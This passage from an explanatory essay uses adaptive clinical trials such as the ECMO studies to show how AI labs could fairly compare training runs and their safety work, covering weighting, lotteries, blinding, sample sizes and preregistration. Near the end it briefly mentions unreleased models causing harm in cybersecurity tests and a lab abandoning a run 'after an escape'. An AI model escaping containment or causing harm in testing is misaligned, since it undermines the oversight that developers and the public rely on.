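| Success | Not treated | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| Failure | Success | 2.5% | 50% | 500% |
| Failure | Failure | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Failure | Not treated | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| **Expected value** | | | **40%** | **50%** |

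The plain average is 10 points too low in expectation. Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, derive a general formula for this error:

$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(n, \hat{p})}{E[n]}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients who receive the treatment and $\hat{p}$ is the share of them who recover. In the example, the covariance is 0.15 and the expected number of patients is 1.5, so the bias is −0.10. With fixed odds of assignment, the covariance and the bias are both zero. In realistic trials the bias is usually small. When Bowden and Trippa simulated trials of 25 patients with the urn rule, the bias was largest for the less effective treatment, so it tends to exaggerate the gap between the two treatments.

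### Weighting by the chance of assignment

The weighted estimate divides each result by the chance that the patient would receive the treatment, given all the earlier results:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{D_i Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

$N$ is the number of patients in the trial. $D_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ received the treatment and 0 otherwise, $Y_i$ is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the patient's chance of being assigned the treatment. A treated patient whose chance was 10% counts ten times, once for themselves and nine times for similar patients who would not have received the treatment. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

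In the fourth row of the table, the first patient's failure counts as 0 and the second patient's success counts as 1/0.1 = 10, so the estimate is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, or 500%. A success rate of 500% is impossible, but rare, very high estimates like this one keep the method right on average by balancing the 45% of cases in which the treatment fails once and is not tried again. If the chance of a second trial after a failure were 1 in 1,000, the same row would give an estimate of 50,000%. The method would still be right on average, but the researchers would learn very little from a single trial.

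If the treatment has no chance of a second trial after a failure, the method fails even on average. There are no rare successes from such trials to weight up, so the expected estimate drops from 50% to 37.5%.

In the Michigan trial, the weights for the nine babies who drew ECMO add up to 11.4. Dividing by the ten babies in the draw gives a survival rate of 114%. The baby who drew conventional care had a one in three chance of that treatment and so counts three times, but the baby died, so the estimated survival rate for conventional care is zero. Bowden and Trippa also describe a version that divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. For the Michigan trial, it gives 100% for ECMO and 0% for conventional care. Weighting can correct for unequal odds, but it can't make up for having only one baby in the draw who received conventional care.

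Better weights help when the odds are lopsided but everyone still has some chance of getting each treatment. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, give less weight to results from periods when an option was very unlikely to be chosen. This adds a small bias but makes the estimates much steadier. Their method still needs data on each option to keep accumulating. If an experiment tries an option a few times and then never again, no method can reliably estimate its true value.

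### Today's patients and later ones

Berry (1989), in *Comment*, argued that the Harvard trial should never have taken place. Berry thought there was already ample evidence for ECMO and that a doctor should not give a patient a treatment the doctor believes is worse. When science and ethics conflict, Berry wrote, "Ethical concerns win." Berry also thought the parents should have received all the available information and chosen for themselves, but the Harvard team did not tell parents about the trial if their baby was in the conventional group. In Berry's view, researchers could have learned what they needed from the records of past patients.

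Ware replied in *Rejoinder* (1989) that the team had not been convinced that ECMO was better, or even as good. They thought that such scanty evidence should not determine the treatment of hundreds or thousands of later babies. Many new treatments look excellent until a randomised trial tests them. Early studies of coronary bypass surgery, for example, led to exaggerated claims, and randomised trials then found that some groups of patients did just as well with medical treatment. On consent, Ware said that the hospitals offered ECMO for this condition only within the trial, so telling the other parents would have added to their distress without helping their babies. Ware conceded that this conflicted with being open with families.

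Both arguments have force. If the conventional group in the British trial had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 more of those babies would have lived, which is a great loss to accept for the sake of evidence. But Berry's alternative was to use records of past patients, and at Harvard such records had badly underestimated survival under conventional care. Doctors elsewhere also did not find the early American evidence convincing. Randomisation seems easier to defend when many later patients stand to benefit and experts really disagree, and harder when most of the people with a disease are already in the trial.

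Shifting the odds is meant as a compromise, but it does not always help the patients in the trial. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, simulated trials of 200 patients in which one treatment worked 25% of the time and the other 35%. One popular method sets the chance of assigning each treatment equal to the current probability that it is the better one. In about 14% of trials, this method gave the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than got the better one. This happened in about 7% of trials with independent coin tosses, and in 1% or less with the urn rule. Robertson and colleagues also report that the Michigan trial put researchers off adaptive assignment for about 20 years, though some large cancer and pneumonia trials have used it since.

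### Where training runs differ

A run that a developer drops after one early test resembles the conventional-care group in the Michigan trial, because both records are too short to judge. More data on the favoured run does not help in judging the dropped one, just as Bartlett's team could have treated another hundred babies with ECMO without learning anything more about conventional care.

The trial differs from the training runs because extra safety work changes the model. Each new baby gave the doctors another observation of ECMO but left the treatment much the same, though the staff may have improved with practice. Retesting run B would correct an unlucky early score, but it would not show $Y_B(h)$, the score B would have reached with the full programme.

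Weighting could help to estimate the average effect of the full programme if a developer assigned it by lottery across many runs. The runs that received it would then represent those that did not. Developers normally pick the run they prefer, so the others have no chance of selection and weighting cannot correct for this. Developers could avoid the problem by giving each run a minimum share of effort. But there are few frontier runs, so the estimates could vary as widely as the one in the fourth row of the table. The Michigan doctors could also adjust the odds within days of treating each baby, whereas a large training run and its safety work can take months.

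A fair comparison is easier to justify with training runs than with patients, because a developer can drop a run, or give it less safety work for the sake of an experiment, without failing anyone in its care. Berry's main objection to randomisation therefore mostly disappears, though the comparison still takes compute and staff time. The people at risk are those whom a released model could harm. Like the later patients in Ware's argument, they depend on what the developer has learned.

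Users also depend on the work done on the model they use, so a developer would have to study the rejected run without taking testers away from that model, or else delay the release. The rejected run would need secure test environments and monitoring, because unreleased models can do harm too, as some of Anthropic's did in its cybersecurity tests.

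## How a lab could compare its runs fairly

A lab with four candidate runs will rarely have enough staff to do a full programme of safety work on each. It can still learn a good deal about the runs it drops by dividing the work into three parts: one split equally among all the runs, one assigned by lottery, and the rest allocated as managers see fit.

### An equal block, a lottery and the managers' choice

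Suppose the lab has 2,000 staff hours for safety work on runs A, B, C and D. It divides the hours into blocks of 200, each with a fixed amount of compute and three rounds of testing and repair. Before the work starts, it records each run's early score and which run the managers prefer. During the work, it logs staff hours, compute and test rounds separately, because testers may examine one run far more often than another in the same number of hours.

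Every run gets one block. The budgets must be equal, but the settings can differ, because identical settings can favour one candidate, as they did in comparisons of optimizers. The lab then picks two of the four runs at random and gives each a second block. Managers allocate the remaining 800 hours. At the end of each stage, the lab saves a snapshot of every run and scores it on new held-out questions. The scores in this example are invented.

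| Run | Score after first block | Second block by lottery | Score after lottery stage | Hours from managers | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | No | 66 | 600 | 75 |
| B | 65 | Yes | 70 | 100 | 71 |
| C | 61 | No | 62 | 100 | 64 |
| D | 62 | Yes | 66 | 0 | 66 |

A finishes 4 points ahead of B, but it led by only 1 point when the two had received equal work. During the lottery stage, B and D gained an average of 4.5 points with a second block, while A and C gained 0.5 without one, so a block added about 4 points. By the end, A had received 300 more hours than B, or one and a half blocks. Even at 3 points a block, which is what A gained from the managers' hours, the extra work would be worth 4.5 points, more than A's whole lead.

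To measure $Y_B(h)$ directly, the lab would have to give B another 300 hours and test it again. The result might make B look slightly better than it should, because by then the testers would know what had worked on A.

| Step | Distortion it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Log of hours, compute and test rounds | Unequal effort that nobody noticed | Differences in staff skill, and lessons carried from one run to another |
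| Equal first block | Unequal effort within that stage | Unequal work before it, and differences in how runs respond to more |
| Lottery for the second block | Managers' preference as a confounder when estimating what a block adds | The luck of the draw |
| New held-out questions | Winner's curse from the early test, and training towards the test | Noise in the new test, and luck in the training run itself |
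| Blind assessors with equal time | Favouritism and much of the detection effect | Clues in the models' answers |

The lab can hide which run the managers favour from assessors by giving the models code names and mixing their answers together. It can also allow the same number of hours for each model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did something similar to check an automated judge. Two of them each labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written an answer, what the judge had decided or how the other person had labelled it. The benefit of blinding is uncertain, because there seems to be no public measurement of how far assessors favour a run they know to be the preferred one, but it adds little work.

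Blinding may not last, however. Chang and colleagues found that a finished model's training run can be recognised from which harmful requests the model answers. A random 50 requests were enough to pick out the right run from 75 about 98% of the time. People who had spent months repairing run A might well recognise it too, so the assessors should not have worked on any of the four runs.

### How many runs it takes

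A lottery among four runs can give only weak evidence. There are six ways to draw two runs out of four, so even if the second block did nothing, the lottery would have a one in six chance of picking the two runs that were going to improve most anyway. With equal groups, a lab needs at least eight runs before any result could be statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

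A rule of thumb from Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives the number of runs needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$:

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between runs that received the same treatment. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. A measured difference usually counts as significant if it exceeds about 2 standard errors. A lab has an 80% chance of measuring a significant difference if the true difference, $d$, is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Solving $d = 2.84\,s\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ gives the rule.

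| True difference | Runs per group | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| $2s$ | 4 | 8 |
| $s$ | 16 | 32 |
| $s/2$ | 64 | 128 |
| $s/4$ | 256 | 512 |

With two runs per group, the smallest difference the lab could reliably detect would be about $2.8s$. If $s$ is 3 points, that is 8.5 points, nearly as much as a full programme of safety work added in the example of runs A and B. The real figure would be larger, because the rule overstates the power of small groups. Lehr calculates that six runs per group give a 72% chance of detection instead of 80%, and two per group would do worse. Measuring each run's gain over its own earlier score helps, because gains probably vary less than scores, making $s$ smaller.

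More testing helps only up to a point. If the lab tests every model $k$ times and averages the results, then

$$s^2 = \sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{k}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the real variation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the noise in one test. Suppose both are 3 points and the lab wants to detect a difference of 3. It needs 32 runs per group with one test each, 18 with nine tests each, and 16 however many tests it adds.

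A single test can be quite noisy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Lehr's rule requires nine tests of each agent to detect a difference of 2 points. Even nine tests of one model, however, provide evidence about only one training run.

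Evidence on how much runs vary is patchier. Average capability scores can be quite stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three repeats of a 3-billion-parameter run scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, though they differed by 1.6 points on a test of grammar. Safety scores may vary more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed.

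Labs that have never repeated a run may be assuming, without noticing, that results don't vary between runs of the same recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges having made this assumption. When it repeated one training recipe with different seeds, the results varied by roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of test questions alone.

A lab can build up 32 runs by holding the same lottery for four runs in each of eight model generations, provided that a block of safety work stays roughly comparable across them. Until then, a result from four runs can still shift the lab's opinion a little.

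### Copies branched from one snapshot

Training a frontier model from scratch is expensive, so a lab may prefer to copy one snapshot many times and test different safety work on each copy. This is efficient because the copies start out identical.

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, such copies were much more alike than separate runs. They took 75 models, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes, and gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then sent the resulting 150 models the same harmful requests. Two copies from the same pretraining run answered nearly the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data.

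The researchers also measured how often each model answered harmful requests at all. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%. If a lab keeps the data fixed, 51% of the variation remains when it compares separate pretraining runs, and 19% when it compares copies of one run. Under Lehr's rule, the required sample size is proportional to the variance, so an experiment that needs 16 separate runs per group would need only about 6 copies (16 × 19/51). This is a rough figure, because all three percentages are very uncertain and the models had only a billion parameters.

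The saving comes from removing the differences between runs, but the lab needs to measure those differences to tell whether A was the better choice. Testing a new repair on copies of A can show that it works on A, but not whether B would have responded as well.

Snapshots and continuations of one run are also easy to mistake for separate runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts each training run as one unit and treats its snapshots, and any further training that starts from them, as repeated measurements of that run. Counting them separately can make results look more precise than they are. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers continued one run from its 90% mark with three sets of data. The final averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, but the three models had shared nine-tenths of their training,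 so separate runs could easily differ by more.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise for large models from the variation among a run's last few snapshots, because repeating the run with new seeds is too expensive. This measures how much the score fluctuates late in one run, but it doesn't show where a second run would have ended up.

A lab that might want to study a dropped run later should keep the run's snapshots, because retraining from the same recipe probably will not recreate it. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using the same seed, data and code. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds were.

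### Small runs as predictors of large ones

According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), training a model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million, if the amount of training data grows with the model. A lab could therefore train the 32 small models that Lehr's rule requires with half the compute needed for the large one. However, the best option for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

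The most direct evidence comes from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which trained 1,050 models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes. Ranking the recipes by their results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two recipes at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. At that accuracy, a ranking of four candidates would put about one of the six pairs in the wrong order. Forecasts that fitted curves to results from several small sizes did no better for the same compute. For some recipes, repeated runs at the largest size had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks, which limits how well any method could predict a single large run.

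The results of small runs also depend heavily on their settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on two versions of a dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version did better at one common learning rate, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. They proposed training the small models with a tiny learning rate, which raised the correlation between the small models' ranking of 23 data recipes and that of fully tuned larger models to above 0.95. The larger models had only 1 billion parameters, so the method still needs testing at frontier scale.

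For changes to the model rather than its data, Lourie and colleagues found that small runs can be a good guide if researchers tune them thoroughly. They could estimate the relationship between model size and loss accurately when they tried 256 combinations of settings per model size, but could not find it with 4 or 16. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The share of settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. So if a lab tunes a few small models only lightly, its results may depend on how lucky it was with the settings.

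They then tried the approach on an old question about transformers, which is whether normalisation layers should go before or after the main calculations. These layers keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The field took nearly three years to settle on placing them before, and the small runs supported the same choice. For much larger models, the forecast depended on the minimum loss each design was assumed to approach. Placing the layers after the calculations eventually came out ahead if the two minimums could differ, but not if they were the same. Small errors grow as a forecast extends further from the data, so the researchers advise against simply picking the design with the lowest predicted loss.

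Rankings can also change when models get modestly larger. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven fine-tuning recipes from a search on a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a model with 7 billion parameters. The top two swapped places and the third fell to fifth, but the two worst stayed at the bottom. This suggests using small runs to rule out poor options and giving the equal blocks of safety work to the few that remain.

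All these predictions are about capability or loss. Small runs are a weaker guide to safety because small models may lack the persistence and skill that make large ones dangerous.

### Runs just above and below a cutoff

Most labs have no lottery to look back on, but their records may contain something close to one. Suppose a lab gave a full programme of safety work to every run that scored at least 70 on an early test. A run with 70.1 and a run with 69.9 probably differ very little in quality, yet one received far more work. If $X$ is the early score, $c$ the cutoff and $Y$ the final score, the effect of the extra work on borderline runs is the jump in the average final score at the cutoff:

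$$\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] \;-\; \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used it to study a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. Everyone who scored above a fixed line received the grant. Applicants just above and just below the line had nearly equal scores, but 26% of the narrow winners later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly missed. Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the others, a difference of about €180,000.

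Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications or citations, either before or after the grant, so looking only at those later grants could mislead someone into thinking that the first committee had spotted the better scientists. Part of the gap in later grants arose because unsuccessful applicants gave up. Only 40% of the near misses applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. A dropped training run is worse off because it gets another chance only if someone puts it forward.

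Narrowly missing a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) seemed to improve junior scientists' later work. Between 1990 and 2005, 561 junior applicants narrowly won a grant and 623 narrowly missed one. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers ranked among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. These percentages cover only scientists who remained active in the NIH system, and a near miss raised the chance of leaving it for good by about 13 percentage points. If the weaker scientists left, the remaining group would look better even if the setback had not improved anyone's work. The gap remained when the original analysis also removed the weakest narrow winners to try to correct for this.

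Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) tested both findings on 14 grant programmes from six funders in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*. Overall, 26% of applicants who had won an early grant won a later one, compared with 15% of those who had not. Near the cutoff the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the overall gap reflected differences between applicants that existed before the first decision. Among those who applied again, near misses had more highly cited papers than narrow winners. But the difference disappeared when Traag and colleagues included everyone near the cutoff, whether or not they had reapplied. They suspect that rejected scientists mainly try again when their work is going well. One referee adds, in the reviews published with the paper, that a single funder, in Austria, seems to account for the whole setback effect.

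A lab could make the same mistake with dropped runs. If engineers revive only those that still look promising, the revived runs will do well, and the lab may conclude that rejection does no harm or that its engineers can rescue any run. The lab should instead follow up every run near the cutoff, including those that nobody wanted to revive.

The method also has stricter requirements than most labs could meet. The cutoff must actually determine which runs get the safety work, and nobody may have helped a favoured run past it. There must also be enough runs close to the cutoff on both sides, and a lab with four runs a generation might have only one on each. Even then, the result applies to runs near the cutoff and may be quite wrong for a run that finished far below it.

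### When the work follows earlier scores

Managers often allocate safety work in several rounds, each time looking at the latest scores. Those scores partly reflect the previous round of work, which makes the records hard to analyse. For example, managers might choose half of 200 small runs by lottery for a first round of safety work, test all 200, and then give a second round mostly to those with high scores.

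| First round | Middle score | Runs | Runs that got a second round | Average final score with second round | Average final score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 80 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Yes | Low | 20 | 5 | 60 | 50 |
| No | High | 40 | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| No | Low | 60 | 15 | 60 | 50 |

Runs with both rounds averaged 78.5 and runs with neither averaged 53.6, a difference of about 25 points. This overstates the rounds' effect, because the managers picked runs that were already doing well. An ordinary regression would correct for this by comparing runs with the same middle score. Among those, the second round adds 10 points and the first adds nothing. The total of 10 is too small, because the first round helped by turning low middle scores into high ones, and comparing runs with equal middle scores hides that benefit.

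Hidden differences in quality would make the regression worse. A run that scores low despite a first round of work is probably a poorer run than one that scores low without it, so the first round could even look harmful.

James Robins, an epidemiologist, developed the g-methods for this problem in medicine, where doctors adjust a treatment to test results that earlier treatment has changed. One of them, the g-formula, calculates what would have happened if every run had received the same sequence of work:

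$$E[Y(a_1, a_2)] = \sum_{l} E[Y \mid a_1, l, a_2]\; P(l \mid a_1)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two rounds of work and $l$ is the middle score. With a first round, 80% of runs get a high middle score, so if every run had both rounds, the average would be 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76. Without a first round, 40% do, so if no run had either round, the average would be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58. Together, the two rounds raise the average by 18 points. Inverse-probability weighting, another g-method, gives the same answer here and also works for the adaptive medical trials.

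The g-formula needs records of everything that influenced both the managers' decisions and the final scores. If managers also relied on a partly correct hunch about which runs were promising, the answer will be wrong. Every kind of run must also have had some chance of each treatment. If no low-scoring run had received a second round, two cells in the table would be empty and nobody could calculate the 76. A round of work must mean much the same thing each time, and work on one run must not affect the others, which is doubtful in a lab where engineers share what they learn. The method also needs many runs. Two hundred is possible with small models but not with frontier ones, where a lab will learn more from the equal block and the lottery than from any later analysis of its records.

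### Registering the comparison in advance

A lab that can choose its measure of success after seeing the scores can usually find one on which its favoured run wins. It can prevent this by writing down, before the work starts, which runs it will compare, how much effort each will get, which test will decide, when it will stop and how it will analyse the results. Medical researchers routinely register trials this way. Chang and colleagues fixed their predictions, and how they would interpret each result, before each experiment, so that readers could tell tested predictions from patterns noticed afterwards.

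Marin, an open project that trains language models, comes close to doing this for whole training runs. It records its experiments publicly on GitHub as they happen, including mistakes. Kilaru and Hall (2025) write in *Stanford's Marin foundation model* that the project also shares its code, data, training settings and logs. This has not required a large staff, since one person kept the project's 32-billion-parameter run going on most days, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

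Marin's records include failed experiments, so outsiders can see how many attempts came before a success, a number missing from most accounts of frontier models. The project's *Selected Experiment Reports* links each experiment to its discussion, its data and often a one-line conclusion, but it can't be used to count every attempt because the list is hand-picked and leaves out experiments that never produced a run or a report. A public entry is weaker than a full registration unless it states beforehand what result would count as success and how much tuning each option will get.

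### Cost, delay and secrecy

The obvious objection is that work on losing runs is wasted. In the four-run example, the equal block and the lottery sent 1,000 of the 2,000 hours to runs the managers did not favour. Blocks of 50 hours would reduce that to 250, but their effects would be smaller and harder to detect.

For a single release, the objection is quite strong. In the earlier example of two runs, true quality and test noise both have a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose both runs would also gain equally from further work. If A leads by 4 points on the early test, there is a 25% chance that B is really better. But learning for certain which run was better would improve the lab's choice by only about 0.45 points on average, because the lab would usually stay with A, and when it switched, B would often be only slightly better. The average gain is about 1.2 points if the runs are tied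 on the early test and 0.06 if A leads by 10.

The comparison becomes worthwhile when later models will inherit A's training method, because a wrong choice then does some harm with each new model. It is also more useful if the runs may respond differently to safety work, since the early scores contain little information about how they will respond.

To avoid delaying a release, the lab can finish A first and return to B's snapshot afterwards. By then everyone will know which run the lab released, so blinding will be harder. The result will also come too late to affect this release, though it could still inform the next one.

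A lab can also register its plan without making it public. It can deposit the plan with an outside auditor, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which reveals nothing about the contents but lets the lab prove later that it hasn't changed them. Afterwards it could publish the number of runs, each run's share of the effort and the difference in scores, without describing the architecture or the data.

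A lab can reasonably skip the comparison if one run leads by far more than noise could explain, if the lab will not reuse the training method, or if it only needs to choose which finished model to release. It can also skip the comparison if continuing a run would be dangerous, as OpenAI may have judged when it abandoned a run after an escape. The lab should still keep the log and the snapshots, which cost little, and should not present the released model's scores as evidence that its training method was the best one it tried.
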